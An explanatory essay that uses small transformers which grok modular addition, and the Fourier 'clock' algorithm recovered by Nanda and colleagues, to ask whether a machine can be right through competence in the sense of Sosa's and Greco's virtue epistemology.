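# Grokked modular addition networks as a case of success through competence

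## Small networks trained on modular addition

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock, where two hours after 11 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Since 2022, machine-learning researchers have used it to test whether a neural network that gives right answers has learned a general method or only memorized its examples. Small networks trained on modular addition memorize their examples early and fail on most other sums. Much later, often after thousands of training steps without visible progress, they learn a general method and start to answer the other sums correctly. Researchers call this late improvement grokking.

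Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, reverse-engineered several of these networks and found that they add by composing rotations around a circle. This result makes the networks relevant to virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the abilities of the knower and distinguishes success through competence from success through luck. The difference is hard to observe in people because nobody can watch the steps by which a mathematician's brain computes a sum, but researchers can trace those steps in a network this small.

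### The task

In modular addition, the count returns to 0 when it reaches a fixed number, the modulus P, so the only numbers used are 0 to P − 1. With P = 113, for example, 55 + 71 gives 13, because the ordinary sum, 126, exceeds 113 by 13. The whole task fits into a square table of 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs. Each pair has one right answer out of 113, so a blind guess succeeds less than 1% of the time. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) calls modular addition the fruit fly of grokking, because researchers can easily train small models on it by the thousand and inspect every part of them.

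In *Grokking*, the paper that began this line of research, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave every number its own arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input marks 55 as larger than 54, or as a number at all. They compare the task to a Sudoku. The network trains on part of the table and has to fill in the rest, and it can learn what a symbol means only from the entries where that symbol occurs. For such a network, addition modulo 96 and multiplication modulo 97 (with zero left out) are the same task, because one table can be turned into the other by renaming the symbols.

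### The parts of the network

Nanda and colleagues used a transformer, the kind of network that underlies large language models, with only one layer. Like any neural network, it is a fixed sequence of simple calculations whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random.

The input consists of three tokens, the units that a transformer takes in: the first number, the second number, and an equals sign. The network represents each token with an embedding, a list of 128 numbers, and adds to it another list that marks the token's position. Four attention heads, working in parallel, then combine information from the tokens, which the network has processed separately until this point. Each head computes what share of each token's numbers to carry over to the position of the equals sign, transforms the mixture with its own weights, and carries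 over the result.

The 128 numbers now at the equals sign then go to 512 neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. A last set of weights turns the neurons' outputs into 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest logit.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of error. The logits are converted into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability. It is about 4.73 when all 113 answers are equally probable and 0 when the right answer has probability 1. After each pass through the training pairs, a program called an optimizer shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The optimizer used here, AdamW, also applies weight decay, which shrinks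 every weight by a small proportion at each step. Weights keep their size only if they keep helping to lower the loss, so training favours solutions with small weights.

Researchers can both read and change all these numbers. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, compares reverse engineering a network to recovering source code from a compiled program. One of the main tools is ablation, in which researchers remove a part of the network, or replace its output, to see what the answers depend on. When Nanda and colleagues set the output of the attention heads to zero in a trained network, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 24.3, far worse than guessing, which showed that the heads are essential. When they cut a side path that carries numbers past the neurons straight to the output, accuracy did not change, so the path is not essential.

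### The discovery of grokking

Alethea Power's team at OpenAI discovered grokking by accident while training a small transformer on arithmetic modulo 97. In one run, the network had become nearly perfect on its training pairs but was useless on the rest. Engineers call this overfitting and normally stop training at that point. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines 'Grok' Data?* (2024), the team member in charge went on vacation and forgot to stop the run, and the others later learned from automatic tests that the network had become accurate on sums outside its training data. The team took the name from "grok", a word the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein coined for an understanding so thorough that the observer becomes part of what he observes.

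The best-known graph in the paper that followed shows a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97, not addition. Accuracy on the training pairs came close to perfect in under 1,000 optimization steps, but accuracy on the remaining pairs hardly moved before step 100,000 and caught up only near step 1,000,000. This run was an extreme case. Power and colleagues switched weight decay off and raised the limit on training steps tenfold to show how late generalization can begin. Most of their other runs used weight decay and stopped at 100,000 steps. With weight decay, the networks needed less than half as many examples to generalize as with most of the alternatives.

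Networks took much longer to generalize when they had less training data. On one task, composing permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when training covered 25 to 30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data raised the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. On some operations, the networks never generalized within the allotted steps. With x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they memorized their training pairs but found no pattern in them, even when training covered 95% of the table. A network can therefore be perfectly accurate on its training pairs without having a general method, so evidence of one has to come from the pairs left out of training.

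Power and colleagues did not work out what procedure their successful networks had learned, but they did have a hint. When they plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition in two dimensions and connected each number to the number eight places further on, the lines formed a circle.

### The experiment of Nanda and colleagues

Nanda and colleagues simplified the network to make it feasible to find the procedure. Their main experiment uses one layer, where Power and colleagues had two, and a modulus of 113. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 pairs and tested it on the rest. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), which uses the same split, reports about 3,830 training pairs and 8,939 test pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained for 40,000 epochs (passes through all the training pairs), using AdamW with a weight decay of 1. The dimensions they report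 imply about 227,000 weights, or some 59 per training pair, so the network had ample room to store the answers one by one. It is still tiny by current standards, and a public rerun of the same set-up, *Grokking on modular addition*, took about 21 minutes on a single graphics card.

Nanda and colleagues trained five networks that differed only in their random seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices. In all five, accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%, and memorization was complete by about epoch 1,400. Accuracy on the test pairs stayed low at first, then climbed to nearly 100% in all five after around 10,000 epochs, though the exact time varied by seed. In the network they studied most closely, the final loss on the test pairs was 0.00000024, which means the probability it assigned to the right answer was, on average, about one four-millionth short of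 1.

This is stronger evidence than a high score on most tests, for two reasons. First, the test pairs are all the pairs left out of training, so there are no other sums modulo 113 on which the network might fail. Second, memorizing the training examples would not be enough to get this score. Since a + b equals b + a, a network that memorized them and ignored the order of the two numbers would correctly answer the roughly 30% of test pairs that appear in training in reverse order, but it could only guess on the other 70%.

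The long delay is a less robust finding than the eventual success. Nanda and colleagues observed it when training covered between 30 and 50% of the pairs. With 60% or more, the networks generalized straight away, and with 10 or 20% they did not generalize within 40,000 epochs. Grokking also did not occur without weight decay or some other form of regularization, meaning training rules that hold back complicated solutions. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) also relies on a small training share, 20%, to produce a phase of memorization in addition modulo 97. Pearce and colleagues call grokking a contingent phenomenon that goes away if the settings are not just right. This has limited bearing on the question of competence, because a network that generalizes at once may add just as well as one that took 10,000 epochs.

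Networks of different designs have succeeded at this task. Pearce and colleagues achieved it for addition modulo 67 with a network that has 24 neurons and no attention. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reproduces grokking in a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images, using pictures instead of symbols. Researchers are still developing the theory of how training produces these solutions. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers an account of training in two-layer networks, from the first steps to the finished model. Later the same year, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) still treats it as partly open why training finds this kind of solution, since a solution can exist without training finding it.

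### Right answers and competence

A right answer does not show how a system reached it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, make this point using the linguistic distinction between performance, which tests measure, and competence, the capacity they are meant to reveal. A language model may do well on an exam because the questions leaked into its training data, or because it picks up on patterns that happen to go with the right answers. Millière and Buckner conclude that research on what such systems can do has to examine their mechanisms as well as their outputs. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined the extreme case of performance without competence, a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up each reply in a gigantic table. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, see grokking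 as a first indication that training can take a network beyond this kind of lookup, since a network that groks appears to replace its large store of examples with something more compact.

Suppose that the pair 55 and 71 was not in the training data, and that the network at epoch 40,000 gives 13. Is it right through competence? The philosopher Ernest Sosa calls a success apt if it comes about through the competence of the one who succeeds, and *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies his contrast between apt and lucky success to AI systems that act correctly while giving faulty explanations. If so, modular addition has an unusually good claim to be the clearest such case on record for a machine, because researchers know exactly which pairs the network trained on, can check it on every possible pair, and have a detailed description of the mechanism that produces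 the 13. The task is very narrow, however, and Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks, described modular arithmetic to Quanta Magazine as "a drop in the ocean" beside everything that networks now do. Even for this task, near-perfect accuracy on the test pairs is not enough to show that the network succeeds through competence. Showing that also requires an account of what it is for a success to come from a competence, and evidence that the 13 came about in that way.

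## What makes a success creditable to a competence

Ernest Sosa, whose work in the early 1980s started virtue epistemology, judges beliefs the way one might judge an archer's shots. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it manifests the archer's skill, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. Sosa credits the archer only with apt shots, and a shot can be both accurate and adroit without being apt. John Greco, in a review of Sosa's *Epistemic Explanations*, gives the example of a skilful shot that an unexpected wind blows off course and another wind blows back. The shot is adroit and accurate, but it isn't apt, because it hits the target only thanks to the wind that blew it back.

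In the same scheme, a belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if it manifests an intellectual competence, and apt if it is true because of that competence. Sosa identifies the basic grade of knowledge with apt belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, the scheme applies to every performance with an aim, including unintentional ones such as a heartbeat. It may therefore extend to a network if the network's outputs have an aim in a similar sense.

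Sosa defined a competence in 2007 as a disposition "with a basis resident in the competent agent" that would, in suitably normal conditions, make success certain or highly likely. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes it more simply as a disposition to succeed, reliably enough, when one tries. A disposition is a property that shows only in certain circumstances, as a glass's fragility shows when it falls and breaks. An apt success shows the competence in the way the breaking shows the fragility.

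Critics such as Robert Roberts and Jay Wood complain that nobody has properly explained what it is to believe something "because of" a competence. Tracing the steps of a small network makes particular cases easier to judge, though it does not define "because".

### Seat, shape and situation

Nobody is competent in all conditions, so Sosa divides a competence into three parts, which he calls seat, shape and situation. For a driver, the seat is the skill that resides in the brain, nerves and body, which a good driver keeps even when asleep. The shape is the driver's present condition, such as being awake and sober. The situation is the surroundings, such as a sound road in good weather. Gómez Alonso (2021) explains in *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences* that a competence is complete only when all three are in place. A good driver who is drunk has the skill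 but not the complete competence.

Anneborg (2020), in *Computing Machinery and Knowledge*, applies this scheme to a self-driving car. The car gets its skill from training on many traffic situations. It is in good shape if it has fuel and no flat tyres, and its situation is the traffic, the road and the weather. Anneborg concludes that such a car can drive home aptly.

For the network of Nanda and colleagues, the seat would be the trained weights, which stay fixed after training. The network is in good shape while its weights are intact and all its parts work. The researchers put it out of shape when they set the output of the attention heads to zero. Its situation is normal when the input has the same form as in training, two numbers below 113 followed by an equals sign.

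According to *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, Sosa has held since 2010 that whether conditions count as normal depends partly on whether a society values good performance in them. For example, people judge eyesight in good light because that is where they mostly rely on it. The researchers chose narrow conditions for the network. Its inability to add modulo 97 does not count against a competence to add modulo 113, but it does show how little that competence covers.

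Sosa also recognizes a higher grade of success. A performance is fully apt if the performer's competent assessment of the chances guides it, as when an archer selects her shots well. Anneborg denies this grade to the self-driving car, which cannot reflect on its own skill. The grokked network cannot do so either, and it has no choice about which sums to attempt. But a lack of choice does not rule out ordinary aptness. Sosa points out in *The Virtue Epistemologists. Interview with Ernest Sosa* (2016) that archers in a competition must shoot when their turn comes and have almost no control over the distance, the light or their own tiredness. They can still hit the target through skill, and the network might deserve this ordinary kind of credit.

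### Competence and success without credit

In 1963, the philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that a belief can be true and well justified without being knowledge. In an example by Linda Zagzebski, a woman called Mary looks into her living room, sees a familiar figure in her husband's chair, and thinks that her husband is in the room. The man is her husband's brother, whom she had no reason to expect in the country. But her husband is also in the room, dozing in another chair where she cannot see him. Mary is good at recognizing her husband, and her belief is true, but her skill does not explain why she is right. In such cases, bad luck that would normally make a justified belief false is followed by good luck that makes it true, just as the archer's second wind undoes the effect of the first.

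Sosa's diagnosis of Gettier cases is that a competence can explain why someone has a belief without explaining why the belief is correct. Jennifer Lackey denies that this deals with all Gettier cases. One of her counterexamples, in *Knowledge and credit* (Lackey 2008), resembles the case of a network doing sums. A student called Isabella spends several days on a long mathematical proof. As a joke, her roommate secretly removes a negation sign from one step, and a day later adds a negation sign to a step. By chance the two changes cancel out, and Isabella reaches a true conclusion. Lackey holds that Isabella deserves partial credit, because she worked competently through many steps, but that she does not know the conclusion.

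Something similar could happen in any calculation with several steps. Two faults in a network might cancel out on a particular pair, and this would not show up in a test score because the answer would be right. A network without faults can also succeed in a way that isn't creditable to its competence. If it has learned to add but has also stored the answers to its training pairs, a stored answer may determine the output. The network is then right, but not through its competence to add.

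### Greco's account

Greco (2004) explains the "because" differently. *Knowledge as Credit for True Belief* starts from the fact that every event has many causes, of which an explanation mentions only the salient ones, often the abnormal ones. Sparks explain a fire in most places, but not in a welding shop, where sparks are always flying. Salience also depends on interests, so someone who wants to stop an engine from smoking will look for a part to replace. On this account, people deserve credit for a true belief only if their own reliable abilities are important in explaining why they got it right.

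Greco illustrates this with two catches by the baseball player Ken Griffey Jr. In one, Griffey runs towards the wall at full speed, leaps and catches the ball. In the other, he trips and falls on his face, and the ball bounces off his head and drops into his glove. He is a great fielder and catches the ball both times, but he deserves credit only for the leaping catch.

Greco argues that abilities are normally salient because people depend on one another for information and need to know who is a good source. In Gettier cases, something odd is more salient than the person's abilities. Any explanation of why Mary is right has to mention the husband in the other chair. But not every oddity removes credit. If a coincidence reminds a detective of a neglected piece of evidence, the detective still deserves credit for solving the crime. Greco suggests that luck removes credit when it lies in arriving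 at the truth given the evidence, but not when it lies in obtaining the evidence.

Credit can therefore depend on who is asking. Bucky Dent, who rarely hit home runs, once knocked the Boston Red Sox out of the play-offs with one that, according to Greco, would have been a routine out in any other ballpark. Boston fans attributed it to luck and New York fans to Dent. Explanations of a network's success can differ in the same way. An engineer who asks why one training run generalized and another did not will point to the weight decay or the share of pairs used for training. Someone who asks why the network gives 13 for 55 + 71 will point to the mechanism that produced that answer.

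Sosa's notion of manifestation suits the case better, because it directs attention to the mechanism regardless of the questioner's interests. Greco himself later argued, in *A (Different) Virtue Epistemology*, that several existing accounts of how a success is attributable to an ability were inadequate, and he proposed a new one.

### Fake barns and safety

Henry is driving through a region where the locals have secretly replaced nearly every barn with a fake. He happens to look at the only real one and correctly takes it for a barn. Unlike in Mary's case, nothing comes between Henry's ability and his success, but he would have been wrong about almost any other barn he looked at. Duncan Pritchard objects that Henry's belief is apt, since it is correct because of his good eyesight, but is obviously not knowledge. If Pritchard is right, knowledge cannot simply be apt belief.

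Some philosophers deny that the belief is apt. Greco did so in 2004, arguing that reliability is relative to an environment and that Henry's eyesight is not reliable among fake barns. In *Knowledge and success from ability* (2009), he argued that barn cases need different treatment from standard Gettier cases. Other philosophers, including John Turri, reject the claim that Henry lacks knowledge, and in experiments the great majority of people without philosophical training also said that he knows. Sosa granted Henry only the basic grade of knowledge in 2007, but by 2021 he granted him reflective knowledge as well.

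Henry's belief lacks what philosophers call safety, roughly because he could easily have held the same belief and been wrong. Greco shows how hard it is to define knowledge by safety. Suppose a woman drops a rubbish bag down the chute and a few minutes later believes that it is in the basement. Most people would say she knows this, although the bag might have got stuck. But they would deny that she knows her lottery ticket will lose, even if the odds against winning are ten million to one. Requiring her to be right in all similar circumstances wrongly rules out her knowledge about the bag, while requiring her to be right in nearly all of them wrongly counts her belief about the ticket as knowledge.

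Sosa has rejected safety as a condition on knowledge since 2007. He argues that a fielder who makes a superb catch under floodlights deserves full credit even if the lights could easily have failed a moment earlier. In his recent terms, such cases lack security. His example is Simone, a fighter pilot who often trains in a simulator without realizing it. When she flies a real mission, she has all her competence and succeeds through it, but she could easily have been in the simulator. Sosa concludes that she has knowledge but not secure knowledge.

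The network that led to the discovery of grokking became competent through similar luck, because someone forgot to stop its training run. Its later answers are no less creditable for that. Greco holds that luck in getting into a situation does not reduce the credit for what one does there, and the same seems true of luck in acquiring an ability.

Nanda and colleagues' network also has hardly any nearby cases that it gets wrong, which would be the equivalent of fake barns. It gets 55 + 72 and 56 + 71 right, along with practically every other pair in the table. Its answers are about as safe as they can be, so the dispute over whether knowledge requires safety makes little difference to this case.

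### Reliability and rote

Competence also differs from reliability, which is only a rate of success. Greco requires that the reliability belong to the person, not just to a method the person might have used by accident. He also denies credit to people who are right because a helpful demon intervened, however often the demon does so. Turri, by contrast, argues that knowledge does not require reliability, since no other kind of achievement does. In his experiments with beliefs from perception and memory, about 80% of people attributed knowledge whether the believer was right 90% of the time or only 10%. If Turri is right, even a network that only occasionally added correctly could deserve credit for the sums it got right.

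Rote recall is a harder problem for the idea that the grokked network is a special case. A machine like Block's that looked up all 12,769 answers in a table would be perfectly reliable, and the basis of its reliability would be in the machine, so it would seem to have a competence on Sosa's definition. Many virtue epistemologists count good memory among the intellectual virtues, and a person who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 is right through competence, not luck. The contrast between apt and lucky success therefore does not separate computing an answer from remembering it.

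Drawing that line requires specifying which competence an answer manifests. In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, Freeborn compares a student who has memorized many separate sums with one who has mastered the rule for carrying digits. A student who has only memorized that 7 + 5 = 12 does not know what 8 + 5 is. Similarly, a network that has only memorized its training pairs has a competence to recall about 3,830 answers, while one that has grokked the task seems to have a competence to add. Without looking inside them, we can distinguish the two networks by the range of their successes. As Beckmann and Queloz put it, someone who has grasped a principle no longer depends on a stock of memorized cases. But range is a good guide only because the researchers withheld the test answers, since a complete lookup table would have the same range.

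### Credit for what others supply

Lackey's best-known objection concerns testimony. In *Why we don't deserve credit for everything we know* (2007), she first argued against the idea that all knowledge deserves credit. In her main example, a visitor named Morris arrives at the railway station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The passer-by, a lifelong Chicago resident, tells him it is two blocks east, and he believes her. According to Lackey, Morris now knows where the tower is, but the credit for his being right belongs almost entirely to the passer-by.

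She argues that a standard for credit strict enough to exclude people in Gettier cases will also exclude Morris. A standard loose enough to include him will also include them, because Henry's eyesight contributes more to his true belief about the barn than Morris's abilities contribute to his belief about the tower.

Lackey's opponents have replied in several ways. Wayne Riggs doubts that Morris knows where the tower is, because he simply trusted a random stranger. Lackey replies that children would then learn very little from their teachers, whose reliability they cannot judge. Greco answers that people who cooperate can share the credit for a success. Sosa grants Morris partial credit and compares him to a quarterback, whose touchdown pass is partly his own achievement but more fully the team's. Lackey answers Sosa with Isabella's proof. If Isabella deserves partial credit and still does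 not know her conclusion, partial credit cannot be what turns a true belief into knowledge.

Lackey raises a strong objection to the thesis that all knowledge deserves credit. But the claim about the grokked network requires only that some successes are creditable to a competence, which she does not deny, and it leaves open whether the network knows anything.

Her examples do raise the question of whose competence a success manifests. The network resembles Morris on its training pairs, because someone else supplied the answers, but nobody supplied the answers to the test pairs. Still, the network did not devise its own training, and another of Lackey's objections applies here. She argues that if people were born with a true belief given to them by natural selection, natural selection would explain why they were right, and they would deserve no credit. A critic could say the same about the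 optimizer that shaped the network's weights. The comparison is imperfect, because training gave the network a way to work out new answers and not just a stock of true ones.

Riggs (2008), in *Two problems of easy credit*, distinguishes two senses of credit. It can mean that someone deserves praise for a success, or only that the success is attributable to them. It would be odd to praise a network for getting a sum right, but that success may still be attributable to it.

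### The argument for the grokked network

These accounts can support an argument that the grokked network is the clearest case of a machine being right through competence:

1. A right answer is creditable if it manifests a stable disposition to answer rightly over a relevant range of questions.
2. A network that has grokked modular addition has such a disposition.
3. Its right answers manifest that disposition.
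4. The competence is the network's own.
5. No other case of a machine being right through its own competence is as well evidenced.

Therefore, the grokked network is the clearest case of a machine being right through competence.

The argument is a reconstruction, and no philosopher seems to have published it in these terms. Beckmann and Queloz come closest. They describe grokking as a transition from rote memorization to "principled understanding", in which a model finds the principle behind the facts it was trained on. Freeborn similarly treats the network as an example of unified understanding, and Millière and Buckner use it as a case study in how researchers can discover a model's algorithm. None of them asks whether the network deserves credit for an individual answer. That question is separate from whether it understands addition, because a system that understands a principle can still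 get a particular answer in some other way. Anneborg applies Sosa's theory to machines, but not to this network.

The first premise simplifies Sosa's view, using the words "stable" and "relevant range" to cover shape and situation. A follower of Greco would replace "manifests" with a phrase about what best explains the success. The premise is also broad enough that the lookup table with 12,769 entries would satisfy it. To support the claim that the network is right through a competence to add, premises 2 and 3 must be about that competence specifically. Accuracy on the test pairs supports premise 2, but supporting premise 3 requires examining how the network works.

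The fifth premise is about how good the evidence is, not how impressive the competence is. In a review of his own post *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda writes that its main achievement was to prove that researchers can reverse-engineer a trained network at all, and that people often overrate the work. An obvious rival is the pocket calculator, which adds more reliably than most people and whose circuits engineers understand completely. The calculator is excluded only if its competence belongs to the engineers who designed the procedure, while the network's competence, which nobody designed, belongs to the network. The fifth premise therefore depends on the fourth, because if a designed procedure can be a machine's own competence, the calculator is a clearer case than the network.

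## The algorithm the network learned

Nanda and colleagues call the network's procedure Fourier multiplication, and other researchers later named it the Clock algorithm. It turns each number into an angle on a circle, adds the two angles, and finds the number whose angle matches the sum.

People do the same when they add hours on a clock. At 11 o'clock the hour hand has turned 11/12 of a full circle. Three hours later it has turned another 3/12, which leaves it at 2. The wrap-around needs no separate step, because a full turn brings the hand back to where it started.

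### From numbers to angles

With P = 113, the network places the numbers 0 to 112 around circles. On a circle with frequency k, n + 1 lies k/113 of a turn after n, so counting from 0 through 112 and back to 0 takes k full turns. If k were 1, the numbers would be in order, as on a simple clock face. The network's circles have larger values of k, which put the numbers in a different order. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five circles, with key frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

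On the circle with frequency k, a number a lies at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and 2π is a full turn. For example, each step on the circle with frequency 14 is 14/113 of a turn, or about 44.6 degrees. Counting up to 55 takes six full turns and another 92/113 of a turn, so 55 lies at 293.1 degrees. Counting up to 71 takes eight full turns and another 90/113 of a turn, so 71 lies at 286.7 degrees.

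The network represents each number a as a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). The embedding has a separate list of weights for each number, and training can set each list independently, so the network does not have to calculate the coordinates. Millière and Buckner describe the embedding as essentially memorizing a rotation for each number. The generalizing mechanism therefore depends on some rote storage, but it stores a position for each of 113 numbers rather than an answer for each of 12,769 pairs. People who add on paper likewise rely on memorized sums of single digits.

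### Adding the angles

The network now has the coordinates of two points and needs those of a third, whose angle is the sum of the other two. Adding the coordinates would not give the right point. The algorithm uses two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

(In the paper, a misprint in the first identity puts cos(wa) where cos(wb) belongs.)

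On the circle with frequency 14, the coordinates of 55 are 0.39 and −0.92, and those of 71 are 0.29 and −0.96. The first identity gives 0.39 × 0.29 − 0.92 × 0.96, which is −0.77. The second gives −0.64. These are the coordinates of 13, which lies at 219.8 degrees on this circle.

This step is the hardest for a neural network. Most of its operations multiply inputs by fixed weights and add the results, which cannot multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb) because both depend on the input. The network can get such products from its attention heads, which multiply the values they carry over by attention weights that depend on the input, and from its neurons, which respond nonlinearly because they replace negative totals with zero.

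### Scoring the candidates

The network has to end up with a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. For each candidate c, it in effect rotates the new point back by the angle of c and takes the first coordinate of the result:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

If c is the right answer, the rotation brings the point back to angle 0, where the cosine reaches its maximum of 1. For every other candidate, the cosine is lower. Because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constant for each candidate, the network can store them as weights, so this step needs only multiplication by those weights and addition. The network then adds the scores from the five circles to get the logit of c.

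For 55 + 71, if all five frequencies count equally, four of the candidates get these scores (the totals come from unrounded values):

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 14 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 21 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 29 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

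The right answer, 13, has the highest score, 5. The next highest score is 2.59, shared by 29 and 110, so the margin is 2.41. Candidates close to the right answer have no advantage. The number 14 is off by only one but scores −1.97, while 29 and 110 are both 16 places away from 13, if the count from 110 wraps from 112 back to 0. The lowest score, −3.77, goes to 1 and 25.

These scores depend only on how far a candidate is from the right answer. For every pair, the right answer scores 5 and the candidates 16 places to either side of it each score 2.59. A network that followed the algorithm exactly would therefore do equally well on training pairs and test pairs. The real network weights the frequencies unequally and only approximates the cosines, so its margins differ somewhat from pair to pair.

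### Why the network uses several frequencies

In principle, a single frequency is enough when P is prime, because then no two numbers share a place on any of the circles. This can fail when P is not prime. On a 12-hour clock with frequency 4, each hour is a third of a turn, so 1, 4, 7 and 10 o'clock fall on the same spot and get the same score.

But with one frequency the margin is tiny. With frequency 14 alone, 13 scores 1, and 5 and 21 each score 0.9985. Both numbers are eight away from 13, and eight steps of 14/113 of a turn come to 112/113, almost a full turn. (Power and colleagues got their circle by connecting numbers eight apart, which suggests that their network had a similar arrangement.) No other single frequency would do better, because every circle has the same 113 places with the numbers in a different order. The right answer always has a neighbour on each side and leads by just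 0.0015.

Combining frequencies helps because each circle puts different numbers next to each other. As Nanda and colleagues explain, a candidate eight places from the right answer scores almost 1 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35. A candidate 16 places away scores well at both but poorly at frequency 52. Only the right answer gets the full score on every circle.

Even a small margin is enough to give the right answer, because the highest logit wins. But training rewards a high probability for the right answer, which requires a clear margin. A network can increase its margin by scaling up all its logits, but that takes larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. To reach the real network's loss, an idealized network with the five frequencies would have to multiply the scores in the table by about 7, and one with a single frequency would have to multiply them by about 10,000.

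In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) prove that if a network's frequencies are chosen at random, the number sufficient for modular addition grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For P = 113, their theorem implies that four random frequencies have at least an even chance of giving the right answer a lead of more than 0.4. They also counted the frequencies in trained networks of several designs, and the counts closely followed a logarithmic curve as the modulus increased. Networks with a single frequency are rare and occur only with unusual training settings.

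*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, which studies networks without attention, describes the combination as a majority vote. It shows that each neuron contributes a signal for the right answer at one frequency, mixed with noise that depends on the input pair. When the neurons are varied enough, most of the noise cancels and the signals add up. For a given number of neurons, the margin was largest when the network used all the available frequencies evenly.

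### Periodic weights

The algorithm is a hypothesis about what the network does, and many other procedures would give the same right answers. Nanda and colleagues support this hypothesis with four kinds of evidence. They first looked for waves in the weights using the Fourier transform, a standard method that rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves and shows how strong each wave is. A list with one entry for each number from 0 to 112 can contain waves of 56 different frequencies.

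Only six of the 56 frequencies had a strength clearly above zero in the embedding, and the rest of the network made significant use of five of them. Further into the network, the share of attention that one head gave to the first number rose and fell with frequency 35 as the inputs changed, and one neuron's output did so with frequency 42. In the logits, only 20 of the 12,769 possible combinations of waves in a and b were strong, and all 20 were products of sines and cosines at the five key frequencies.

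The network's use of only a few frequencies makes it very unlikely that it simply stores its answers one by one. Storing answers would not favour particular frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues expect stored answers to be spread over all of them. Random weights would not produce this pattern either.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) provides a check on whether the Fourier transform would find a few strong waves in any network that has learned arithmetic. Nguyen used the same design and training settings but trained the network to multiply modulo 113, leaving out zero. With the numbers in their usual order, the embedding contained all frequencies about equally, and none of the 512 neurons had most of its strength at a single frequency. Other researchers had obtained similar results and concluded that networks multiply in a different way.

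Nguyen then reordered the numbers. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two powers of 3 adds their exponents. Listing the numbers by exponent therefore turns multiplication into addition modulo 112, much as renaming the symbols does in the examples of Power and colleagues. In this order, the embedding had four key frequencies, and 496 of the 512 neurons had over 85% of their strength at one frequency. The Fourier test can therefore fail, which makes a pass informative, but a failure may only mean that the researcher listed the numbers in the wrong order.

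Finding waves in the weights does not show that the network uses them to add. Millière and Buckner compare this problem to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the letters from the ripples, but that would not mean the pond represents them. For example, the embedding clearly contains a sixth frequency, but the later parts of the network make little use of it.

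### Reading the sum from the neurons

To find out what the network does with the waves, Nanda and colleagues examined the weights that turn the outputs of its 512 neurons into logits. These weights could combine the outputs in up to 113 independent ways, but they use only about ten, a sine and a cosine for each of the five key frequencies. Approximating the weights with these ten leaves out less than 0.55% of their size. The logits therefore depend almost entirely on ten weighted sums of the neurons' outputs.

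If the network uses the algorithm, these ten quantities must be cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at each of the five frequencies. The researchers calculated the quantities for all pairs, and the predicted formula accounted for between 93.2% and 98.2% of each quantity's variation from pair to pair. At frequency 14, for example, the main terms of the first quantity were 44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb). This nearly fits the identity for the cosine of a sum, which requires two coefficients of equal size with a minus sign between them.

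The signs and sizes of the coefficients show that the network adds. Periodic weights alone would not show this, because a network that computed something else could have them too. A network that subtracted b from a could represent its inputs on the same circles, but for each frequency w it would compute cos(wa)cos(wb) + sin(wa)sin(wb), whereas addition requires a minus sign between the two products.

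The final logits also fit the algorithm. The network produces about 1.44 million of them, one for each candidate answer to each pair. A formula with five adjustable numbers, the weights of cos(w(a + b − c)) at the five frequencies, accounted for 95% of their variation. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's logits with the formula's, the loss on test pairs fell from 0.00000024 to 0.000000047, so the 5% that the formula misses does not improve the answers to new sums.

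*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* applies the same test to a network that takes pictures of numbers and produces a picture of the answer. The quantities this network used to produce its output also consisted mainly of the products in the two identities, with the right signs.

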